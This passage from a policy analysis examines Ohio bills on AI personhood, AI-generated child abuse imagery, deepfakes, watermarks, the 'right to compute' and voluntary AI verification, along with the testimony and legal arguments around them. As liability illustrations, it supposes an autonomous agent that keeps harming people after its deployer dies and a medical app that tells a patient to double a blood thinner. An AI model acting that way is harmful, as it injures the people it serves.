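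The concern about liability is more convincing, since Air Canada did try to blame its chatbot. Lawmakers and jurists have also seriously considered AI personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest has since discussed legal rights for AI in a law journal. Ehrett (2026), a lawyer writing for the Institute for Family Studies, describes both in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*. Legal personhood for AI is easier to rule out before any system has it or anyone has a financial stake in it.

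Companies are the obvious precedent for a legal person that isn't human. The law treats them as persons because this is useful for making contracts and owning property, Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. People run a company, and a court can use its assets to pay a judgment, but an AI system has no assets unless someone supplies them. Sital Kalantry, a law professor at Seattle University, told SAN that if a self-driving car were a legal person, someone it injured might be unable to hold its maker liable.

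It is also unclear what the "person" would be. A chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centers, and Ehrett asks whether the interface or the model would be responsible.

HB 469 does not change the legal personhood of companies. An AI company could still argue that its chatbot's output is the company's own speech, which Ehrett considers perhaps the most straightforward route to something like AI personhood. A state law could not block that argument, because the First Amendment overrides state law.

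Some critics think the bill could leave victims with nobody to sue. *Open letter to Ohio House Reps*, which its author emailed to committee members and posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI agent that keeps running and causing harm after the person who deployed it dies. The agent controls enough Bitcoin to compensate its victims and offers to pay, but under HB 469 a court could not hear a claim against it. A commenter replied that an agent with an unknown deployer is like an anonymous hacker's virus, which courts handle without making the virus a legal person.

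The reply is mostly right. HB 469 would treat the Bitcoin as the property of the person responsible for the agent, so victims could pursue it through that person's estate. They might still recover nothing if the deadline for claims had passed or if nobody could get the agent's passwords. But a right to sue the agent itself would help only if the agent chose to pay, because a court has little way to force it.

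### Three hearings and no amendments

Claggett presented the bill to his committee on 21 October 2025. "Humans are responsible, humans are liable before the court," he said, as Signal Ohio reported.

Two supporters testified on 4 November. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the bill would close "a dangerous loophole" for companies that deploy AI and then disclaim its actions. John Crisp, founder of the Toledo company FalconForge AI, wanted the state to go further and require audit trails showing "which human made which decision", The Blade reported. The introduced bill does not require audit trails, but they would be a useful addition. In the bakery's case, a log could show whether an employee had approved the order or typed the wrong quantity.

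At the third hearing, on 13 November, David Edmonson of TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, opposed the bill. The Ohio House lists the other two witnesses, Cory Scott of Cleveland State University and Stephanie Stock of Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom, as interested parties. TechNet argued that existing law already covers defective design and that the bill's liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. This exaggerates the risk, but the bill's definition of "owner" does give developers some reason to worry.

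Scott, who heads the university's Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection, thought the bill commendable but suggested four changes, according to Evans:

- **Definition of AI:** Lawmakers should narrow it, because it covers spellcheckers and GPS navigation.
- **Safety duty:** An order to "prioritize" safety is too abstract. Companies should have to disclose how they assessed risks during development.
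- **Product liability:** It generally doesn't cover software. If lawmakers extend it, they should exempt open-source developers, who could find the burden prohibitive.
- **Sentience:** The bill should use "consciousness" instead, because animals are sentient but nobody treats them as rational decision-makers.

Scott is right about the definition, and Ehrett also writes that it seems to cover almost everything "from calculators on up". The breadth is harmless in the bans, such as the one on marriage, because they forbid things nobody tries to do with simple devices, but it matters more for the duties. Read literally, the bill could require a driver to notify the authorities that a GPS device was involved in a fatal crash, because the driver "operates" an AI system.

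Scott's proposal on sentience is less helpful. HB 469 already denies AI systems both sentience and consciousness. Scott takes consciousness to include autonomy and reflective thought, but many philosophers use the word for any experience, including an animal's pain. Under that definition, replacing one word with the other would change very little.

Claggett told Evans that amendments were coming and that he planned to "tighten up" the definition of AI. As of 9 November 2026, almost a year later, the House's record listed no amendments to the bill and no hearing after the third. Claggett may have a new draft that he hasn't made public. As chairman, he could have scheduled a vote at any time.

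### Whether a statute can settle what AI feels

Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, agree with Claggett that people should not be able to marry ChatGPT and that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, but they object to his declaring AI nonsentient by statute. In *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), they point out that the law denies animals personhood without declaring that animals have no feelings. They argue that whether a being has feelings is a question of fact and "not a matter for the law to decide".

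They also ask whether the bill could stop a patient with an AI-driven brain implant from marrying. This is far-fetched, because the patient would still be a natural person and the implant would be the AI system.

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a 2026 essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. These estimates are guesses about an unsolved problem, but they are too high to justify declaring every future system nonsentient. Such a law "does nothing to change the underlying facts", according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

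Defenders of HB 469 can reply that it sets only legal status. The declaration applies "for all purposes under the laws of this state", so scientists could still study AI consciousness and publish their findings. Things are often treated as true for legal purposes whether or not they are natural facts. For example, an adopted child is legally the child of the adoptive parents.

This is a fair reading of the text, but it makes the declaration unnecessary, because the liability rules and the bans on personhood, marriage, company roles and property would all work without it. Claggett also described a larger aim to Evans, which is to separate sentient beings from things that will "forever and always be non-sentient". He bases the distinction on *imago dei*, the belief that God made humans in his image. Yet he also argued that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. Donkeys almost certainly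 have feelings but are not legal persons, so his example shows that Ohio can deny personhood without ruling on sentience.

The declaration would not last "forever", since a later legislature could repeal it by an ordinary vote. Rost's essay proposes making lawmakers reconsider it, either by having the law expire unless they renew it or by requiring a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Either would improve the bill, although an expiry date on the whole chapter would also put the liability rules at risk. Deleting the declaration would be simpler, and Claggett would keep every rule he needs to hold people responsible for their machines.

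## Bills on deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material

SB 163 is closer to becoming law than any of the bills described so far. It would make AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) a crime, extend identity fraud to cover fake versions of a person's face or voice, and require watermarks on AI-generated images and videos. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026 after seven hearings, and the full Senate passed it 30–0 that day. A week later, the House referred it to Claggett's Technology and Innovation Committee. The sponsors, Republican Sens. Louis Blessing and Terry Johnson, testified there on 2 June, and the Ohio House's *Senate Bill 163* page listed no later hearing as of 4 December.

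SB 163 is therefore probably one of the eight bills the Ohio Capital Journal counted. HB 786, a narrower bill on AI-generated CSAM, is in the House Judiciary Committee, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 786* page, so it is not one of the eight. HB 185, which would let people sue over the misuse of their likeness, is in Claggett's committee.

SB 163 needs only a committee vote and a House vote to reach the governor, plus a second Senate vote if the House changes the text. The legislature could hold those votes in the two weeks before its deadline. It probably won't, since the committee hasn't acted on the bill in six months, but Claggett and Huffman could still get it passed without changing the Senate's version.

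### The gap in Ohio law

WCPO reported in May that Enough Abuse, a child advocacy group, counts Ohio among five states with no law making AI-generated child sexual abuse material a crime. HB 786's sponsors also say 45 other states have acted, according to Ohio House Republicans' *State Reps. Williams, Klopfenstein Introduce Legislation Combating AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). Davis (2026) reports in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* that MultiState, a firm that tracks state AI laws, counted only 28 states in January that ban creating such material. Enough Abuse and MultiState may be counting different offenses, since a state can ban sharing or possessing these images without separately banning their creation.

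Ohio's general obscenity law may already make it a crime to create or sell some of this material, but the offense is a lower-level felony, and the law does not cover private possession.

Federal law goes further, banning obscene images of child sexual abuse even if no real child appears in them. It also treats an image altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act as child pornography. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including AI forgeries. Childlight, a research institute that studies child sexual exploitation, considers the federal laws relatively robust but finds a gap for images of fictitious children. Prosecutors can still bring charges over those images, but they have to prove that the images are obscene.

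James Strahler of Columbus pleaded guilty in federal court on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and had put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos. His phone held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. He later received a 15-year prison sentence, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

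WCPO described Strahler as the first person in the country convicted of creating such material, but prosecutors said only that they believed he was the first convicted under the Take It Down Act.

Strahler's case shows that federal prosecutors can punish the worst offenders without an Ohio law. But his victims first went to the Hilliard police and the Delaware County sheriff, who had to refer the case to the FBI. A state law would matter most in smaller cases that federal prosecutors don't have time to take, because county prosecutors could bring charges.

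### How SB 163 and HB 786 treat images of children

Both bills would extend three existing Ohio offenses to AI-generated images: those covering obscene material involving minors, material showing minors in sexual activity, and nude images of minors. For the first two, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the character of the material, and a mistake about the child's age is no defense. The nudity offense does not specify a mental state, but Ohio courts require at least recklessness.

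The Ohio General Assembly's *Sub. S. B. No. 163* and *H. B. No. 786* set the same felony levels. WCPO reported in May that SB 163 would make creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material a third-degree felony, but the version the Senate passed makes it a second-degree felony, as HB 786 does. According to WCPO, a second-degree felony can bring up to eight years in prison and a $15,000 fine.

| Conduct | Felony level in both bills | Children covered by SB 163 | Children covered by HB 786 |
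|---|---|---|---|
| Making or distributing obscene images | Second degree | Real or invented | Identifiable and real |
| Possessing obscene images | Fourth degree; third after an earlier conviction | Real or invented | Identifiable and real |
| Making or distributing images of sexual activity | Second degree | Identifiable and real | Identifiable and real |
| Possessing images of sexual activity | Fourth degree; third after an earlier conviction | Identifiable and real | Identifiable and real |
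| Making or transferring nude images | Second degree | Identifiable and real | Identifiable and real |
| Possessing or viewing nude images | Fifth degree; fourth after an earlier conviction | Identifiable and real | Identifiable and real |

HB 786 would not cover a realistic AI-generated image of a child who doesn't exist. Even when an offender started from a photograph of a real child, the state would have to show that the child was identifiable. SB 163 avoids this problem for obscene images, as long as a reasonable person would believe that the image showed an actual minor, which excludes cartoons.

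Both bills keep the exceptions in current law for doctors, teachers, researchers, judges and others with a proper purpose. The nudity offense also has an exception for artistic purposes and separate rules on parental consent.

Fleeson and Keller (2026), in *S.B. 163 Bill Analysis*, warn that courts might find the new offenses unconstitutional, because the US Supreme Court struck down a similar federal law in 2002. The warning is fair but somewhat overstated. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Court objected that the federal law banned images of invented children even when the images were not obscene. SB 163 covers invented children only in obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Court also left in place a separate ban on altered images of identifiable children, which are the other images both bills cover.

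The ban on possession is more vulnerable. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. It later made an exception for child pornography, but based it on the harm to the real children in the pictures. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI images of invented children, and prosecutors appealed. An Ohio court could dismiss a possession charge under SB 163 on the same grounds and leave the offenses of making and distributing such images in place.

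HB 786 has made far less progress than SB 163. Reps. Roy Klopfenstein and Josh Williams, both Republicans, introduced it on 24 March, and the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibit artificial depiction of a minor for obscene purposes*. It had not yet had a hearing on 8 April, and the committee had not reported it by late July. SB 163 includes nearly everything in HB 786 and has already passed the Senate, so the House has little reason to start again with the narrower bill.

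### Cloned voices and damaged reputations

Blessing told the Statehouse News Bureau that criminals use AI-generated voices to convince older people that their child is calling to ask for money. SB 163 would make it identity fraud to use a "replica" of someone's voice or likeness to knowingly or intentionally induce a financial decision, unless the person copied had expressly consented. The penalty would depend on the sum and the victim. If a caller imitated a grandson's voice and took $8,000 from his 70-year-old grandmother, the crime would normally be a third-degree felony. Because she is over 65, it would rise to a second-degree felony, and the offender would owe a fine of up to $50,000 and full restitution to her.

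The bill would also make it identity fraud to create, use or share a sexual or nude replica of an adult without consent. Unlike the Take It Down Act, this clause would apply even if the image's creator never published it. Victims could sue as well. Companies that make the software would be exempt unless they committed the offense themselves.

Another clause is much too broad. It would forbid making or using a replica to harm the reputation of any person or organization. The offense would be at least a fifth-degree felony, and the bill has no exception for satire or political speech. The lawful-purpose defense that applies to some other kinds of identity fraud would not apply. A comedian who used a realistic imitation of a senator's voice to make the senator look foolish could face a felony charge.

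Fleeson and Keller warn of constitutional problems only in the provisions on images of children, but this clause seems more likely to fail in court. The House could fix it by limiting the offense to replicas that a reasonable person would take as a factual record and exempting parody and commentary.

### Whether watermarks would help

SB 163 would require AI systems to put a visible watermark on the images and videos they generate. Companies that offer such systems to Ohio consumers would also have to include "provenance data" with generated images, videos, text and audio. This is embedded or attached information about where the content came from and how it has changed.

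Anyone can crop out a visible mark, and a screenshot often strips out embedded data. The bill would let the attorney general seek up to $10,000 from someone who removes a watermark, but only if the person acted knowingly, intended to deceive and wanted to hide the use of AI, and the state would first have to find them. A civil penalty is unlikely to deter someone already willing to commit a felony, and that person could avoid watermarks by running a freely available model on a home computer. Strahler's collection of more than 100 models suggests that switching tools is easy.

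Watermarks would help more when the person making an image doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If a joke image spreads beyond its original audience, a visible mark could stop some viewers from believing it. This benefit is modest, and the bill gives companies little incentive to add watermarks. The $10,000 penalty applies to removing a watermark, not to failing to include one, though a company that ignored the requirement would risk an injunction and lawsuits for damages.

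The main dispute in the Senate was over those lawsuits. In March, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Alliance for Civil Justice asked senators to leave enforcement to the attorney general (Evans 2026, *The question of who has standing to sue*). Tony Long, the alliance's chairman, gave the hypothetical example of a tire shop with AI-generated images on its website. He said a competitor could hire a hacker to remove the watermarks, then sue the shop and gain access to its business records.

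The example is weak because the bill penalizes the person who removes a watermark, which would be the hacker. Blessing replied that an attorney general who took donations from technology companies could decline to enforce the law. The version the Senate passed is a reasonable compromise. An injured person must first complain to the attorney general, and can sue for damages only if the office has not sued within six months. That should discourage nuisance suits, although six months is a long wait for someone whose business a fake video is ruining.

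### House Bill 185 and the right to one's likeness

Ohio law already protects a person's name, voice and image, but only if they have commercial value and someone uses them for a commercial purpose, so it helps a famous athlete far more than a schoolteacher. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 185* would drop both conditions and generally require written consent to use anyone's likeness, regardless of what the user knew or intended.

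A separate part of the bill covers "malicious" deepfakes, meaning false recordings whose creator intends the falsehood to harm someone. It would ban making one for distribution without the depicted person's written consent, and would also ban distributing one recklessly. A person who shared a damaging fake while ignoring obvious signs that it was false could be liable.

Offenders would pay damages to the victim, although WCPO described the consequences as civil penalties of tens of thousands of dollars. For example, a blackmailer might fake a recording of a Dayton teacher insulting her students and demand $5,000 not to post it. The teacher could claim between $2,500 and $10,000 without proving any financial loss, and up to $5,000 more because of the extortion. A court could also award punitive damages and order the blackmailer to destroy the recording. The threat would be extortion, a third-degree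 felony.

A malicious deepfake would be lawful if the context made it clear that it was fake, as in a parody, or if it had a conspicuous disclaimer naming whoever was responsible. For political advertisements, only the disclaimer exception would apply. Neither exception would apply to pornographic deepfakes or those depicting someone under 17.

H.B. 185 would separately exempt broadcasters and streaming services that are paid to carry a deepfake. Briggs (2025), in *H.B. 185 Bill Analysis*, writes that this exemption would not cover pornographic or underage material either, but the bill's text removes only the parody and disclaimer exceptions in those cases. The sponsors probably did not intend to protect a streaming service that is paid to show a pornographic deepfake, and they could fix this with one cross-reference.

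The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major film studios, opposed the bill in September 2025. It argued that the likeness rule would make the scenes in *Forrest Gump* where the hero meets past presidents "presumptively impermissible", according to Mahoning Matters' *Ohio deepfake bill built on name image and likeness law*. The bill would narrow the current exemption for films by excluding realistic copies that viewers would confuse with the real person. But it would keep exemptions for material of political or newsworthy value and for uses that the First Amendment protects. If sued over the *Forrest Gump* scenes, the studio would probably win, though it might have to pay for a trial first.

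Ty Mathews did not help the sponsors' argument at that hearing when he told Claggett that a filmmaker would need his permission to portray him "in a disparaging way", then conceded that a public figure may have been a bad example. The association also wanted to restore the requirement of a commercial purpose, which Adam Mathews said would "gut the bill". He is right, since most victims of deepfakes have no commercial image to protect. The association's request for explicit protection of satire, commentary and criticism is easier to accept because the sponsors would give up very little.

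The committee has heard HB 185 five times, most recently on 2 June 2026, with support from Attorney General Dave Yost, the Ohio Association of Broadcasters and the advocacy group Public Citizen, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 185* page. It has not voted on the bill. In the previous term, a committee reported an earlier version, but the full House never passed it, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 367* page.

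### AI images in the 2026 campaigns

Ohio requires political advertisements to disclose who paid for them, but not whether they use AI. During the 2026 campaigns, the conservative group Ohio Flyer PAC posted an AI-generated video of former US senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, refusing to leave a birthday party. In a Republican primary for the state Senate, Craig Reidel sent voters a mailer with an AI-generated image of his opponent, Rep. Jim Hoops, among drag queens. A doctored animation showed Hoops dunking a basketball on a teenage girl. WCPO found no AI disclaimer on any of them. Reidel won the nomination, but WCPO's report does not show that the images decided the race.

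HB 185 might require a disclaimer on the Brown video, if a court found that it looked like an authentic record and that its makers intended the falsehood to harm Brown. The bill might not cover the Hoops mailer, because its definition of a deepfake refers to recordings and media "in an electronic format". Under SB 163's clause on reputations, the people behind the Brown video could face a fourth-degree felony charge, one level higher than usual because Brown is over 65.

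HB 410, a 2024 bill by Rep. Joe Miller, an Amherst Democrat, would have required a disclaimer on any deepfake that someone knowingly created and spread to deceive people and influence an election. On an image or video, the disclaimer would have had to be at least as large as the largest other text. An audio clip would have needed a spoken warning at the beginning and end. In the last 90 days before an election, the bill would have banned such deepfakes even with a disclaimer. People harmed by a violation could have sued, but Wendel's *H.B. 410 Bill Analysis* (2024) found no criminal or administrative penalty in the bill.

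FastDemocracy's *Regulate dissemination of deepfake media to influence an election* shows that HB 410 had two Republicans among its 13 cosponsors but never left the House Criminal Justice Committee, which received it in April 2024. The bill expired at the end of that year. HB 362, a similar bill in the current term, is before the House General Government Committee.

Wendel warned that HB 410 could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects many false statements about candidates. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled Ohio's ban on false campaign statements unconstitutional. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because its size requirement could make a disclaimer fill the whole screen of a parody video. The judge struck down the law the following year.

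HB 410's 90-day ban would probably have failed for the same reasons, and its rule on text size was close to California's. A short, readable label on realistic fakes, with an exception for obvious parody, would have a better chance. By January 2026, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political communications that Ohio could copy from, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. Candidates can also sue for defamation under existing law, but a court is unlikely to rule before the election.

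## Bills that would limit, replace or postpone regulation: House Bills 392, 628 and 663

Three of the AI bills sent to Claggett's committee would restrain regulators more than companies or postpone regulation. HB 392, the Ohio Right to Compute Act, would make it harder for cities and state agencies to restrict computing. HB 628 would let private organizations check AI systems and would shield companies from many lawsuits if their systems pass. HB 663 would create a commission to recommend rules by the end of 2028. Rep. Tex Fischer, a Boardman Republican, sponsors or cosponsors all three.

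### House Bill 392 and the right to compute

The Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392*, the version the committee reported, would let a city, county, township or state agency restrict the development, deployment, possession or lawful use of a "computational resource" only through a "narrowly tailored" rule that serves a "compelling governmental interest". The term covers almost anything that handles data, from an algorithm to a data center.

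Courts call this kind of test strict scrutiny and usually reserve it for laws that burden a fundamental right, such as free speech, or that classify people by race. An ordinary business regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and governments nearly always win under that standard. HB 392 would protect a company's software from a city council's regulations roughly as strongly as the US Constitution protects political speech.

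Suppose Akron bans landlords from using AI software to score rental applicants, after tenants complain that errors in their records led the software to reject them. A landlord sues, and the court works through four questions:

1. **Does the bill cover the body that made the rule?** Yes. A city is a political subdivision. If the General Assembly passed the same ban, the test would not apply, because the bill exempts the legislature.
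2. **Does the rule restrict a lawful use of computing?** Yes. Landlords could lawfully use the software before the ordinance. Akron could not answer that its own ban had made the use unlawful, since that argument would leave the bill with no effect.
3. **Is there a compelling interest?** Perhaps. The bill lists several, including preventing fraud and protecting minors from harmful AI content. Fair access to housing is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. The harder part for Akron is that the interest must be one that the city cannot achieve without burdening lawful computing. The landlord could argue that Akron should penalize unfair rejections, whatever tool the landlord used.
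4. **Is the rule narrowly tailored?** Probably not. The ban covers accurate software as well as faulty software, and a narrower rule could let rejected applicants see and correct their records.

Under HB 392, Akron would probably lose a court challenge to its ban. It would have a better chance if it replaced the ban with a right to correct errors, but it would still need to explain why federal law, which already lets tenants dispute mistakes in screening reports, was not enough. Without HB 392, a court would probably uphold the original ban if it did not conflict with another state law.

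HB 392 does not specify who has the burden of proof. Courts would probably put it on the government, as they do in constitutional cases. The bill also gives companies no express right to sue or collect damages, so a landlord would have to ask a court to declare the ordinance invalid, or cite the bill as a defense against a fine.

HB 392 would not stop lawmakers from enacting HB 524 or any of the other AI bills, but it could make some later laws harder to carry out. For example, if lawmakers told the Department of Insurance to write detailed rules on AI in claims decisions, an insurer could challenge any rule that went beyond what the statute required.

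Cities would have a strong counterargument. The Ohio Constitution gives cities and villages "home rule", the power to govern themselves and adopt local regulations that don't conflict with the state's general laws. In *Canton v. State* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a statute is not a general law if it merely limits what cities can legislate and sets no rule of conduct for citizens. In 2017 the court used that test to strike down parts of a state law restricting traffic cameras. HB 392's central clause also appears to limit cities without setting a rule for citizens. The state could reply that the bill as a whole also regulates private operators of critical infrastructure, but the duty it places on them is separate from what a city may do about landlords. Home rule doesn't protect townships or state agencies, so HB 392 might bind them while leaving many city ordinances in force.

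### A new duty for AI that runs critical infrastructure

HB 392 would also add one regulation, requiring anyone who uses AI to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power plant or a water treatment plant, to have a risk management policy. The policy would have to follow federal regulations and either the AI risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology or another recognized standard. One alternative the bill names is the international "4200" standard, presumably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems.

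The duty would not apply to cybersecurity tools, to AI that does only procedural or preparatory work, or to AI that merely carries out decisions a person has already made. For example, it would cover a system that decides how much chlorine to add at a water plant, but not one that drafts the plant's maintenance schedule.

This rule is sensible, but the bill does little to enforce it. An operator could wait for a "reasonable period" after switching the system on before adopting a policy. No agency would check the policy, and the bill has no penalty for operating without one. The duty would also apply to public bodies. In *H.B. 392 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Cape (2025) expects state and local governments that use AI in this way to bear the cost of writing and adopting their policies.

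### The committee's vote and the wait since June

The committee heard HB 392 for the fifth time on 9 June 2026 and reported it to the full House the next day by nine votes to four, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Journal, Wednesday, June 10, 2026* (2026). The nine in favor were all Republicans, including Claggett and Ty Mathews, and the four against were Democrats, including Cockley.

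Vice Chair Heidi Workman, a Republican, moved two amendments to the text. Compared with the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 392*, the bill as introduced, they changed four things:

| Subject | As introduced | As reported | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelling interest | An interest "of the highest order" | The interest must also be "in protecting the public" | Excludes goals such as saving a city money |
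| Nuisances | Preventing and remedying those from data centers | Remedying those from any computing infrastructure | Covers more facilities but no longer mentions prevention |
| Government employees | Not mentioned | Rules on employees' use of AI count as a compelling interest | Makes it easier to defend a city's own AI policy |
| AI in critical infrastructure | Follow the federal framework, another standard and federal regulations | Follow federal regulations and one framework or standard | Reduces the paperwork |

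The change for government employees fixed a problem in the original wording, which might have let a clerk challenge a city policy against pasting residents' tax records into a public chatbot.

The Ohio House of Representatives lists one amendment at the November 2025 hearing and another in February 2026. If these are the two that Workman moved, the bill's final wording was ready four months before the vote.

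The committee can therefore amend an AI bill and advance it when its majority wants to. HB 185 and HB 524 have each had as many hearings but no vote, so the number of hearings doesn't explain the difference in outcome.

HB 392 has left committee but still needs a vote of the full House and every step in the Senate. The House placed it on the calendar on 10 June, and by late November the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page showed no action after the June hearing and no Senate committee. The bill will probably expire with those that never left Claggett's committee. Claggett is not responsible for the delay, because House leaders decide when a reported bill gets a floor vote.

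### The arguments over House Bill 392

Six outside groups testified for House Bill 392: Americans for Prosperity, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, the Buckeye Institute, the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. They are mostly free-market organizations, and the Chamber represents businesses. R Street's written testimony is Thierer's *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (2026). The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) called the bill "an excellent first start" but suggested two improvements.

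Greg Lawson made the fullest case for House Bill 392 in The Buckeye Institute's *HB392 Will Position Ohio as National Leader in AI* (2025). He argued that the bill would stop local governments from imposing "a patchwork of contradictory rules", that clear rules would attract investment and keep graduates in Ohio, and that heavy regulation elsewhere had helped China gain ground in AI.

The patchwork argument is the best of these. A company that serves customers across Ohio would find it expensive to follow different AI rules in Akron, Dayton and Toledo. But in testimony, Lawson cited no Ohio ordinance that causes this problem, and HB 392 would not create a uniform rule, because cities could still regulate and judges would rule on each ordinance separately. Supporters can reasonably answer that many councils would drop a rule rather than pay lawyers to defend it. If the aim is uniformity, the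 legislature could achieve it more directly by setting a statewide standard for a particular use of AI.

Lawson's economic case relies on a claim that data center investments "alone account for 92 percent of U.S. economic growth". The figure appears to come from the economist Jason Furman, who was describing investment in information processing equipment and software in the first half of 2025, a much broader category than data centers. Furman's figure also doesn't show how much growth the country would have had without the investment, since some of the money and electricity would have gone to other uses. Data centers do bring Ohio investment, but their owners choose sites mainly for power, land and taxes, and the risk of a local AI ordinance is unlikely to matter as much. The point about China is weaker still, because an Akron rule on tenant screening would not slow a national AI industry.

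The only outside opponent on the record is Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group. The strongest environmental objection is that HB 392 could limit local control over data centers, which can use large amounts of water and power. The bill's definition of a computational resource includes "infrastructure", so a village's pause on new data centers while it studied their water use might have to pass strict scrutiny.

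Supporters can reply that the bill still lets governments deal with nuisances and protect critical infrastructure. For example, a village could justify limits by showing that a proposed data center would overload its water plant. Supporters can also argue that an ordinary zoning rule, such as a height limit on all industrial buildings, restricts construction rather than computing.

These replies cover some cases but not the most common one. The reported version mentions remedying a nuisance but no longer mentions preventing one, and a village has far more power over a noisy data center before construction than after. Once the data center is running, the village can ask for quieter fans but can hardly ask the owner to move. Restoring the word "preventing" would answer much of this objection, and supporters would give up little.

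### House Bill 628: who would check AI systems

HB 628, which Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025, would create a license for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check whether AI systems keep particular risks at an acceptable level. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) points out that no organization would have to apply for a license and no company would have to have its AI checked.

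Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, an organization that wants a license to verify AI systems would propose its own safety standards instead of using standards written by the state. It would name the risks it plans to check, define an acceptable level for each, and choose the measurements and targets that show whether a system meets that level. It would also explain how it would monitor approved systems, investigate problems and withdraw approval. For a chatbot, a verifier might propose a maximum rate of replies that give self-harm instructions and measure that rate in thousands of sample conversations.

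The attorney general could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The license would list the risks the organization may verify. The attorney general could pass this work to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Advisory Council and would appoint all its members. Council members could not work for AI companies or directly own shares in them. For a year after leaving the council, they could not work for an AI company or a verifier.

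A licensed verifier could change its standards as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the changes. This would help standards keep up with AI, but a weakened standard could be in force for six months before the state objected.

### What a verified company would gain

A company whose AI had passed would gain a "rebuttable presumption against liability" if someone sued over personal injury or property damage. The court would start by assuming the company was not liable, and the person suing would have to overcome that assumption.

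Suppose a licensed verifier checks an app that tells patients how to adjust their medication for the risk of dangerous dosing advice, and approves it. The app then tells a woman in Canton to double her dose of a blood thinner, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding. The presumption would apply because the app was approved at the time, the verifier had checked for the risk that led to her injury, and the verifier's license covered that kind of app.

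To win, she would have to prove that the company did at least one of six things:

- acted intentionally, willfully or recklessly
- misled the verifier to get approval
- broke a promise it had made to the verifier
- failed to meet a condition of the approval
- failed to disclose a new risk or another fact that the verifier required
- failed to make a correction that the verifier had ordered

She would also have to prove that this conduct led to her injury. She would need "clear and convincing" evidence of both points, a higher standard than in most civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

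Ordinary negligence is not on the list. If the company skipped a test that any competent developer would have run but the verifier had not asked for, the woman would lose, because the company was negligent but not reckless and hid nothing. HB 628's presumption would therefore come close to giving a verified company immunity from negligence claims, as long as it follows its verifier's rules.

Although verification under HB 628 is voluntary, a verifier's approval would carry enough legal weight to decide many cases in the company's favor. Claggett's HB 469, by contrast, would give no legal weight to a company's own assurance that its product was "aligned". Approval under HB 628 would not protect a company from a civil penalty under HB 524, because the presumption covers only claims for injury or property damage.

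Murphy (2026), in *H.B. 628 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expects the presumption to affect very few lawsuits, at least in the near term. That forecast is reasonable for planning court budgets, but the presumption would still affect the people in those few cases, and their number would grow as more companies sold AI products that could hurt someone.

### The testimony, and the risk of capture

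The committee heard HB 628 three times in March 2026, and all five outside witnesses at the second hearing supported it, according to the Ohio House. One was Justin Barnes of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which also supported HB 392. Another was Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backed HB 469 to hold companies responsible for their AI.

Lauren Wilson, a senior director at the nonprofit Fathom, argued for the bill's voluntary framework, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

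Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, also testified in support. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, are known for proposing "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete for business under government supervision. Their proposal has the government decide what results the private regulators must achieve and requires companies to hire one. HB 628 keeps the competition but drops these two important parts, so the verifier proposes the results and a company can choose not to hire one.

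Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, a free-market group, spoke at the third hearing without taking a side. Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*, another AI-written summary, reports that he called the bill "soft law", or "governance without government". He thought it could balance innovation and risk, but warned lawmakers not to let it become mandatory in practice.

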